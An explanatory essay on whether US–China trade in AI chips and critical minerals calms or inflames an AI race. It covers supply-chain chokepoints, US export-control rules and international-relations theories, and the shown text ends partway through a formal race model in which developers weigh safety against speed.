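# Does trade in AI chips calm or inflame the US–China AI race?

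## Who depends on whom for AI chips

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each relies on the other for some of what it needs to build AI systems. Developers train and run large AI models on AI chips, specialized processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. American firms design the most powerful of these chips, and Chinese firms want to buy them. Chinese refineries supply most of the gallium, graphite and rare earths that electronics makers use. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese government has responded by requiring licenses for mineral exports and, in 2026, by limiting its own companies' purchases of American chips. By November 2026, the sale of AI hardware had become central to economic relations between the two countries (The Business Times, *AI chips, rare earths and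 trade*, 2026).

People disagree about whether this trade calms the rivalry or inflames it. A country that would lose its chips or minerals in a dispute has a reason to avoid one. It also has reason to fear its supplier, build its own supply, and move quickly while it can still buy.

### What counts as a race

A capabilities race is a competition in which each state speeds up AI development because it fears the other will get ahead. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on motive. Companies in both countries would spend heavily on AI for profit even without a foreign rival, so growing budgets alone do not prove a race. The reasons governments give are somewhat better evidence. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, loosened a limit on chip sales to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for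 Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In the preamble, BIS still cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority".

Four signs help to tell whether the chip trade is calming the race or feeding it:

- Spending and speed on AI capability, meaning the money, computing power and urgency that each country puts into more capable systems.
- Effort at self-sufficiency, meaning work toward making the needed chips and tools at home.
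- Use of economic coercion, meaning cutoffs, or threats of them, that one government uses to extract something from the other.
- Safety cooperation, meaning joint or reciprocal steps by the two governments to reduce dangers from advanced AI.

Coercion and the drive for self-sufficiency can move in different directions. In January 2026 the US government eased its limits on one chip, Nvidia's H200, a step away from coercion. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the same chip to depend less on American technology, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). US export restrictions might likewise slow Chinese AI development for some years while pushing the Chinese government to invest heavily in chip factories.

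Self-sufficiency is the most ambiguous of the four, because a country that makes its own chips has less to fear from a cutoff but also less to lose from a fight. Not every export control is an attempt to coerce. Officials long adjusted controls only when threats or technology changed and kept them out of negotiations, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. A control is denial if the government would not trade it away for anything and becomes leverage once the government offers to lift it in return for a concession, though the effect on a firm that cannot get its chips may be the same.

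### The supply chain of one chip

The H200 is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia, the Californian company that designed it, has newer and more powerful chips, but the H200 is the one the January 2026 policy opened to Chinese buyers.

The main US role in the chip supply chain is design. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists accelerator design, chip-design software, manufacturing equipment and cloud services as US strengths, and older types of chip, assembly and testing as China's. The US government can therefore stop Nvidia's sales directly and deny Chinese designers the software they need. Trade statistics understate this power. In *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Beaumier and Cartwright (2024) mapped the industry as four networks: design, raw materials, manufacturing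 equipment and assembled chips. The United States accounted for just 13% of world trade in assembled chips in 2019 and held a central position only in design, but that position was enough to let it decide who received chips made in other countries.

To manufacture an H200, a factory prints Nvidia's pattern onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that can do this, so the Dutch government can cut off any chipmaker from new EUV machines. It withholds them from China, partly because the United States urged it to. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict Chinese access to chip-making tools, according to the American Action Forum, a US policy institute.

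TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. The United States depends on TSMC too, because Nvidia designs its chips but would have very little to sell without TSMC to make them. Taiwan's government could in principle refuse to supply either country, but it has little freedom to refuse the United States because it relies on American military support. China claims Taiwan, and a Chinese blockade of the island would cut off both American and Chinese customers.

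Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron took 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). South Korea could therefore halt most AI chip production anywhere. The United States uses its own rules to keep HBM from China, requiring a license for sales there under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

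CXMT, China's leading producer of DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, held 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10% a quarter earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to come under more pressure as its rivals ship a new and costlier generation of HBM.

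The dependence runs the other way for minerals, though little of what China refines ends up in the H200's silicon. Gallium goes into power electronics, and rare earths go into the magnets of motors, including those in factory equipment. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared these inputs with the rest of the chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a supplier with 90% of the market contributes 8,100. US antitrust agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table lists Akimitsu's score for each part of the chain and the government best placed to cut buyers off.

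| Stage | Index | Government best placed to cut off supply |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | Netherlands, with US influence |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | China |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | China |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | Taiwan, with US influence |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | China |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | South Korea, then the United States |
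| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | United States, weakly |
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | None |

The AI supply chain becomes much more concentrated closer to its physical inputs. About a dozen providers make the AI models that get most of the public attention, but several of the things needed to build those models each come from a single firm or country.

China, as the buyer, can also block the trade. The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but the Chinese government then required import licenses, which it granted case by case. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large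 internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. A Chinese company may also rent H200s in a foreign data center and use them remotely, but then the host country can also cut off its access.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

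Market shares show who could start a cutoff, but they are a poorer guide to who would suffer more from it and for how long. *Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity, the harm a cutoff does at once, before anyone has changed policy, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after the country has adjusted as well as it can. Suppose two countries import the same share of their oil, but only one has oil fields it can open at moderate expense. An embargo hurts both equally in the first month, but only the country without such fields is badly vulnerable. Keohane and Nye held that vulnerability matters more for power, because a threat loses force when the target can find a way around it.

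China's position in chips includes both. It is sensitive because, when H200 deliveries stop, Chinese internet companies lose computing power that they want immediately, as demand for it is growing. They can then turn to domestic chips, older stock or rented machines, so losing this one product does less lasting harm. Beijing's decision to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong suggests either that it thinks the lasting harm is bearable or that it will accept a painful shortage now to become more independent later, and the import figures are consistent with both explanations.

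China is vulnerable to losing access to EUV machines because ASML is the only supplier. To replace them, China would have to reproduce decades of work in optics, light sources and precision engineering. Chinese factories can partly make up for the lack of EUV machines with older tools, but at higher cost and with more defective chips.

The United States is highly sensitive to losing its supply of rare earths and gallium, but it can reduce its vulnerability over time. Akimitsu points out that these inputs make up a tiny part of a finished product's cost, so a higher price barely matters, but a factory that can't get them at all has to stop production. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu finds that geographic concentration is lowest in reserves and highest in refining. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminum ores, which many countries have. China's dominance therefore rests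 on processing plants that other countries could build within several years, if they were willing to pay more for the output than China's costs.

This suggests that Chinese leverage over minerals is strongest in the first months of a cutoff, and that American and Dutch leverage over chip-making tools should last longer. How much longer is uncertain, and each side is working to shorten the time the other's leverage lasts. Beaumier and Cartwright note that once a state exploits a chokepoint (a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny the product to others), companies and governments start to rearrange the network to bypass it. Each use of a chokepoint gives the target a reason to reduce its dependence, so coercion and self-sufficiency often rise together.

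### Licenses, lists and rules that reach abroad

According to Beaumier and Cartwright, a government can use a chokepoint only if it has legal or physical authority over the central point of the network and the regulatory capacity to shut it.

The basic American control on chip exports is the license, which the seller of a controlled item must request from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS reviews applications under a stated policy. It nearly always refuses under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application individually. In January 2026 it moved the H200 and similar chips from denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number of units sold for use in the United States. The recipient must screen out unauthorized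 remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must enter the country, incur a 25% tariff and pass its test before it can go to China.

The Entity List names foreign firms and institutions to which nobody may ship specified goods without a license, including some goods that other buyers in the same country can receive without one. In a single update, BIS added 140 entities, mostly Chinese with some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Listed firms can respond by trading through new, unlisted companies, which BIS then has to find.

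The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods from foreign factories when the manufacturer has relied on specified American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. A Taiwanese company that makes a chip for a Chinese customer may therefore need permission from Washington. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its rules in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Allies resent this kind of reach, so the US government has offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt matching controls.

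China's main counterpart is the mineral export license. An exporter of a listed material applies to the Ministry of Commerce and discloses the foreign buyer and the intended use. The ministry may refuse or delay the application, and a delay is enough to stop a foreign factory that keeps only a few weeks of stock. Licensing lets Beijing tighten or relax supply from month to month without announcing an embargo.

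### How US rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips need a license mainly by a number that it calls total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's chip entry is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers count each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length corrects for this: 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of their scores. If the result varies with precision,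 the highest counts.

NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200. That figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the zeros in the data and doubles the nominal speed. US rules count only "dense" calculation, without the shortcut, so the number has to be halved:

H200: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figure leads to the same score. Tom's Hardware arrives at 15,832 too, and at 20,800 for a competing chip, AMD's MI325X.

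The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit under earlier limits. It performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second:

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H200 is 6.7 times as powerful by this measure, which roughly matches the sixfold gap reported in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*.

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, and the H200's score is more than three times that. A lower class begins at 2,400, just above the H20's score. To stop designers from splitting one large processor into several small ones, BIS also controls chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS will consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which include the H200 and the MI325X.

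TPP measures only how fast a chip calculates. A fast chip may still sit idle while it waits for data, and IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that faster memory allows developers to train larger models and use each chip more efficiently. The 2026 policy therefore sets a separate memory speed limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, compared with the H200's 4,800. BIS also applies TPP to whole data centers. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H200s.

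## Theories of how trade affects rivalry

Montesquieu and Kant thought that commerce made states more peaceful toward each other. Many scholars still defend a version of this view, called the commercial peace, which holds that states that trade with and invest in each other are less likely to come into conflict. Realists, who explain world politics as a competition between states for power and security, usually disagree. According to the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, they see interdependence as vulnerability and think that a vulnerable state may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. The essay finds considerable evidence for both views.

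### How trade could restrain conflict

The simplest argument for the commercial peace is that countries usually stop trading when they fight, so each loses its gains from trade. The more they trade, the more each stands to lose and the more reason their leaders have to settle. If trade between the United States and China broke down, Nvidia would lose billions of dollars in sales and Chinese internet companies would be short of computing power.

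In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) argued that the cost of losing trade rarely prevents a fight. In their example, two states dispute $100. The winner takes everything, each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each side $20. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 from a fight, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. They fight only if they fail to find such a split, usually because one side doesn't know how determined the other is. Suppose only state B knows what a fight would cost it, which could be anything from $0 to $40. B will claim a low cost whether or not it has one, and state A can't check, so A offers $30, which is just enough for an average opponent. If B's real cost is below $20, B refuses and fights.

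Now suppose the two states also trade, which is worth $10 to each, and a fight would end that trade. A knows that B wants to keep its $10, so A offers only $20. As before, B refuses if its cost of fighting is below $20. The trade has improved A's bargaining position without making war less likely.

This result depends on A making the offer that suits an average opponent. If A instead makes the offer with the best expected return for itself, the same numbers support the older argument. Without trade, A should offer $40, and there is a one-in-four chance that B's cost of fighting is below $10 and it fights. With trade, A should still offer $40, and B always accepts. A no longer gains by offering less, because it would lose $10 of its own from trade if B fought. So the prospect of losing trade can restrain a dispute, especially when the side making the demands would lose too.

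The trade also has to be large enough to matter. A major war costs so much that losing trade usually adds little to the total. Gartzke (2017) reports in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* that since the Second World War, fewer than 4% of country pairs have traded enough to substantially change the cost of a war, or even of a serious military dispute.

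Another argument for the commercial peace is about who gains from trade. Benjamin Fordham, in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), points out that the gains go mostly to companies and investors, so leaders need some reason to care about them. Exporters may press a government to keep the peace, or the government may value what trade adds to its military strength. But some domestic groups gain when trade stops, and Fordham notes that they may encourage hostility. In the chip trade, Nvidia gains from open sales, while Chinese chip designers gain from barriers to Nvidia. The amount of trade may therefore matter less than which groups influence the government. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites research that ties the peaceful effect of trade more to trade policy and domestic interests than to the level of trade.

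Gartzke and colleagues prefer the explanation that trade and finance let governments show resolve without using force. Others have more reason to believe a government is determined when it damages a relationship it profits from than when it merely says so. In the Suez crisis of 1956, for example, Britain and France attacked Egypt on October 31 after Egypt had nationalized the canal. On November 5, the US government began selling British pounds. The US Treasury secretary told Britain that unless it withdrew, the sales would continue and the United States would block British access to reserves at the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire on November 6. The United States had shown its resolve by putting at risk a monetary system it valued, without having to threaten its allies with force.

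Gartzke and his co-authors think that capital markets carry such signals better than trade in goods, because investors react to small changes in political risk. They add that a useful signal has to hurt both sides, because a state that hurts only itself proves its resolve but weakens its bargaining position.

Chip restrictions hurt both sides but are hard to read as signals. When the US government blocks H200 sales, Nvidia loses revenue, and accepting that loss suggests resolve. But the block also slows Chinese AI development, which American officials may want in any case. When the Chinese government leaves H200s in Hong Kong, its internet companies go without them, but its chipmakers gain customers. Neither government can easily tell whether the other is accepting a loss to send a message or pursuing a policy it would have chosen anyway.

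### The expected chance of a cutoff

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland proposed "trade expectations theory", which holds that dependence on trade calms a state if its leaders expect the trade to continue and alarms it if they expect to lose it.

Copeland illustrates trade dependence with a numerical example in his reply to the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues. Two countries start with economies of 100 units each and no trade. Trade raises the economy of one of them, Y, to 110. If its partner later cuts it off, Y falls to 85, because it has come to rely on materials, investment and markets that it no longer has. Copeland measures Y's dependence as the full 25-unit drop. He complains that liberals count only the 10 units that Y gained from trade, and realists only the 15 units that it would fall below its starting point.

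If *p* is the chance of a cutoff, the expected size of Y's economy is:

(1 − *p*) × 110 + *p* × 85 = 110 − 25*p*

Y does better by trading than by staying at 100 as long as *p* is below 40%. Compare a more dependent country, which would reach 120 with trade but fall to 70 after a cutoff:

| Expected chance of a cutoff | Moderate dependence (110 or 85) | Heavy dependence (120 or 70) |
|---|---|---|
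| 10% | 107.5 | 115 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 95 | 90 |

The heavily dependent country has more to gain from good relations if it puts the chance of a cutoff at 10%, but more to fear if it puts the chance at 60%, even though the amount of trade is the same.

A country that already trades can't return to 100 without loss, so it compares its prospects under continued trade with what it could get by acting now, whether by conciliating its supplier, building its own industry, threatening the supplier or going to war. As *p* rises, waiting looks worse, which makes the riskier options more attractive by comparison.

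One reviewer objected that a country can recover from a cutoff by rebuilding its lost industries. Copeland answered that great powers care about their position relative to others. If a country takes five years to return to its original level of 100 while its rivals grow to between 115 and 130, it is less secure even though it has recovered. He argues that Japanese leaders in 1941 thought Japan might eventually recover from the American oil embargo, but that the United States and the Soviet Union would overtake it in regional military power in the meantime. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, where a country that spent five years replacing its chip supply could find its rivals several generations of models ahead.

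Fear of a trade cutoff can also cause one. An importing country that doubts its supplier stockpiles goods and builds alternatives. The supplier takes this as preparation for a conflict and restricts sales, which convinces the importer that it was right to worry. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. He does not think the spiral is inevitable, because leaders who understand the danger have reason to hold back and negotiate.

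He also says that the country that gains more from trade in relative terms usually becomes more vulnerable to losing it. H200 sales fit this trade-off well. China gets better chips than it can yet make in quantity, and comes to rely on an American license. The United States earns revenue but has to worry about what the chips will do for Chinese AI.

The theory is weakest on where expectations come from. Monteiro and Debs object that Copeland doesn't trace them to objective features of the international system, and Gartzke complains that the book has too little on how leaders form beliefs. Without such an account, the theory explains past wars more easily than it predicts new disputes. When the US government moved the H200 from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review in January 2026, a Chinese official could have concluded either that access was improving or that it now depended on one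 administration's mood.

Gartzke also points out that accurate expectations may not help. Even if both governments foresee the effects of trade correctly and agree about them, the one that stands to lose relative power will still dislike the arrangement. For trade to calm the rivalry, the seller therefore has to feel safe as well as the buyer. An American official who thinks that H200s help Chinese AI more than the revenue helps the United States has a reason to restrict them, even if Chinese buyers feel secure about their supply.

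### Dependence as power

The economist Albert Hirschman was interested in who could exploit trade more than in whether it prevented war. His *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) described how Nazi Germany used lopsided trade to coerce other countries. A small country might send much of its exports to Germany while providing only a small share of Germany's imports, so ending the trade would hurt the small country far more.

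Copeland's example shows how large this power can be. He supposes that Y's partner, X, gains 7 units from trade and would fall to 95 if trade ended, a loss of 12 units, while Y would lose 25. Y should therefore accept any demand that would reduce its total by less than 25 units. X would lose 12 units if it carried out its threat to end trade, but it avoids that loss if Y believes the threat and gives in.

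A government that wants leverage over a customer has reason to keep selling, because a customer it has already cut off has little left to lose. This gives American officials a reason other than peace to allow H200 sales. It also explains why Chinese officials might refuse a chip that their companies want.

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the Cold War, thought that close interdependence brings states into closer contact and so gives them more to quarrel about. He observed that some of the bloodiest wars have been civil wars, fought between people whose affairs were closely connected. He also expected states to try to control what they depend on, or to depend on it less. By this logic, ending the chip trade could remove a source of friction. His is the only view discussed here that suggests a cutoff could be calming, but it fits a capabilities race poorly, because two governments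 that fear each other's AI will still fear it after they stop trading chips, and each may know less about what the other is building.

### Hubs and the states that control them

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies networks rather than the pairs of countries that Hirschman studied. Through a network, a state can hurt a target that it barely trades with. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, most of its renewed penalties applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States. The penalties mattered largely because the United States held a central position in the world's financial network.

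A network consists of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. In many economic networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Hubs form because newcomers join the service that most others already use, large suppliers have lower costs, and well-connected firms learn more from their partners. Companies create hubs while pursuing profit and efficiency, and governments later discover they can use them. Markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure don't usually develop hubs, so the theory applies much better to EUV machines than to ordinary memory chips.

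In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and the company's American competitors worried about relying on it, so they founded SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, which made it a much bigger chokepoint than the potential one the banks had avoided.

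Farrell and Newman describe two ways to use a hub. The panopticon effect is the ability to watch what passes through it. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe all the inmates. The chokepoint effect is the ability to restrict or penalize others' use of the hub. Britain had both abilities before the First World War. As the center of world trade, finance and insurance, it could see where strategic goods were going. It also had a near monopoly on international communications, and planned extensively to use this against its enemies' economies.

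Beaumier and Cartwright took from this theory their two conditions for using a chokepoint: jurisdiction over the hub and institutions able to act on it. The same conditions apply to the panopticon. If they agreed, the United States and its European allies could use SWIFT both to collect information and to cut off users. With the internet, the United States could compel American companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that another state be excluded.

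The US government meets both conditions for advanced chips. Its foreign direct product rule gives it legal reach over factories abroad, and BIS enforces the rule through a licensing system. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, described the 2022 rules as covering every such chip "on the planet" (quoted in Farrell and Newman, *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, 2023). China has jurisdiction over its mineral refineries and has more recently built the institutions to use it. Licensing also gives both governments a modest panopticon, since applicants have to disclose who is buying and often why. A government that bans a trade outright loses this information or has to get it from spies and customs records.

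### The price of escape

Hubs are hard to leave because everyone has to move at once. A bank, for example, gains nothing by joining a new messaging service that no other bank uses. But over time, states do look for ways around hubs. Farrell and Newman recount how Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless communication.

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger formally model the choice between gains from trade and security in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant country threatens to suspend trade or financial services unless other countries do as it asks. They comply if doing so harms them less than losing the relationship would, so the value of their best alternative limits what the dominant country can demand. Other countries anticipate this and can invest in alternatives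 beforehand, giving up some of the gains from trade to be more secure.

Copeland's country Y can serve as a rough illustration. Suppose Y subsidizes a domestic industry that is less efficient than its foreign supplier. Y's economy shrinks from 110 to 107 while trade lasts, but a cutoff would reduce it only to 98 instead of 85. Y would now lose 9 units in a cutoff rather than 25, so the most its supplier can extract also falls from 25 to 9. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff, the expected size of Y's economy is 107 − 9*p* with the subsidy and 110 − 25*p* without it. The subsidy gives the larger expected economy when *p* is above about 19%.

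Without a substitute, Y should prefer trade to isolation unless the chance of a cutoff exceeds 40%. A 19% chance is enough to justify building a substitute, and once Y has one, it should prefer trade until the chance reaches about 78%. Between 19% and about 78%, Y both buys from abroad and subsidizes a replacement. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that China's purchases of American chips are consistent with its spending on its own chip industry.

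Clayton and his co-authors also conclude that a supplier's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole market, so a small alternative source can greatly weaken that power. If a country can get 5% of its chips elsewhere, an increase to 10% doubles what it would have left after a cutoff. They add that countries may withdraw too far from a shared system. Each departure makes the system less useful to those who remain, but a government protecting itself doesn't consider their loss, so the world can end up more divided than any country wanted.

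The supplier can see its leverage shrinking and may use it while it still can, or it may not mind losing it. Beaumier and Cartwright note that a state may deliberately use a chokepoint to reshape a network, forcing others into arrangements that strengthen its own position. If American officials mainly want Chinese AI to be several years behind, they may accept that their controls will be less useful as threats later.

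### Do these theories apply to an AI race?

Commercial peace theory is about war, and most of the research behind it counts military disputes. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, for example, finds that trade reduced military conflict between countries from 1962 to 2014. A capabilities race differs from war because the two sides can race and trade at the same time. China can buy H200s and use them to train models that compete with American ones. Trade may even shift a rivalry toward nonmilitary conflict. Gartzke and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairs of liberal states had fewer militarized conflicts than other pairs but more conflicts of other kinds.

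The argument from lost trade therefore applies only partly to an AI race. The prospect of losing trade would restrain a race if one side made its sales conditional on the other's restraint in AI, which neither government has done with the H200. Trade expectations theory applies better because it concerns relative power and the fear of falling behind, which also drives a capabilities race. The theory of weaponized interdependence helps explain coercion and the search for substitutes but explains little about how fast anyone builds AI.

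Some analysts doubt that chips make a good weapon. *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) uses semiconductors as its example of how hard it is to weaponize interdependence, particularly in supply chains. Chips are probably harder to control than payments, because a company can stockpile chips, smuggle them or rent them in another country, but can't do the same with access to SWIFT. To restrict chips, the United States also needs help from several other governments that control parts of the supply chain.

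Farrell and Newman's theory allows for this last problem. They expect governments to have to coordinate when hubs lie in more than one country, as the United States and Europe did over SWIFT. Beaumier and Cartwright judge that the United States has weaponized chips successfully, and point to Huawei, which lost access to advanced chips that China couldn't make. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success, because depriving one company of a product for a few years is much easier than holding back a whole country's industry.

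### The silicon shield

Other critics accept that trade can deter conflict but think its volume is the wrong measure. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that deterrence comes from goods a country can't replace, so a billion dollars of lithography optics can matter more than ten billion dollars of steel. Russia traded heavily with Europe but still invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it then redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption.

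Pham and Scholten apply this to the "silicon shield", the popular idea that TSMC's factories protect Taiwan because both China and the United States would lose too much from a war there. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, the factories would give China a reason to invade, because it could capture them and jump to the technological frontier. But TSMC needs Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, which makes invasion self-defeating. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. Mark Liu, as TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", and ASML and TSMC reportedly have a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

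In their view, American policy is weakening this protection. Export controls force China to replace foreign suppliers, and once it has done so, it will have less to lose from a war over Taiwan. The more than $50 billion in American subsidies for domestic chip factories reduces what the United States would lose. They recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They concede that their case assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects a war soon, or who thinks a few years' lead in AI would be decisive, could reasonably prefer broad controls now.

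Copeland's theory suggests a problem with Pham and Scholten's argument. Access to a good deters a country from war only if the country expects to keep that access by staying at peace. China already can't buy EUV machines or the most powerful AI chips, so it wouldn't lose them by attacking Taiwan. Pham and Scholten reply that China still relies on Western suppliers for much else. This is true, but each new restriction reduces what China can buy from them. If restrictions went far enough, a blockade of Taiwan would cut the United States off from most of its advanced chips, while China would lose few that it was still allowed to buy.

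### When both sides hold chokepoints

Farrell and Newman's 2019 article was mainly about American power. Their 2025 essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, is about what happens once other states have learned the same methods. China had built its own export-control system and used its hold on rare earths to get the United States to negotiate. Farrell and Newman argued that the US government was learning what it is like to be coerced, while weakening the institutions it would need to respond.

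Mutual chokepoints let each side punish the other, but this may not produce stability. Gartzke compares the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Trade makes a collision more damaging, so both would rather give way than crash, but each still prefers that the other give way first. He observed in 2017 that the United States and China were trying to intimidate each other with threats that were possible only because they traded. This suggests frequent threats and partial cutoffs, but few complete breaks.

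A chokepoint loses its force as the target finds substitutes, which weakens the comparison some people draw between mutual chokepoints and nuclear deterrence. China has an incentive to use its leverage over minerals before other countries build refineries, and the United States has an incentive to use its leverage over chips before Chinese producers catch up. Fear of retaliation may hold both back for a time, but each also has good reason to reduce its dependence on the other first.

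### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most over what happens when chip trade continues under threat. The commercial peace theory predicts that both governments will hold back because they still have something to lose, while Copeland's theory predicts that the race will speed up. The table applies each theory to the four signs of a race. None of these scholars developed their theories to explain AI safety talks, so the last column extends their reasoning. A dash means that a theory has no clear implication.

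| Theory | Chip trade | Capability spending | Self-sufficiency | Coercion | Safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial peace | Open | Slight restraint | Low | Rare | Easier |
| | Threatened | Slight restraint | Some | Limited by its cost | Still possible |
| | Cut | No restraint | High | More likely | Harder |
| Trade expectations | Open, and likely to stay so | Restrained | Low | Rare | Easier |
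| | Threatened | Rising | High | Rising | Harder |
| | Cut | Highest | Highest | High, with some risk of force | Hardest |
| Interdependence as friction (Waltz) | Open | — | Moderate | Frequent | Harder |
| | Threatened | — | High | Frequent | Harder |
| | Cut | — | High | Less frequent | Slightly easier |
| Weaponized interdependence | Open | — | Low until a state exploits a hub | Possible at any time | — |
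| | Threatened | — | Rising | Highest | A possible bargaining chip |
| | Cut | — | Highest | Moves to other chokepoints | — |

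## Formal models of an AI race with chip restrictions

Cutting off a rival's chip supply may weaken it but also make it more desperate. Formal models can show how these effects combine, given numerical inputs. In most race models, a developer can get ahead by skipping safety precautions, but this increases the chance of an accident that harms everyone.

### The basic race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

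A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is called "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore covers both hostility and whatever else a team loses by coming second.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. It can also cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as:

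*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

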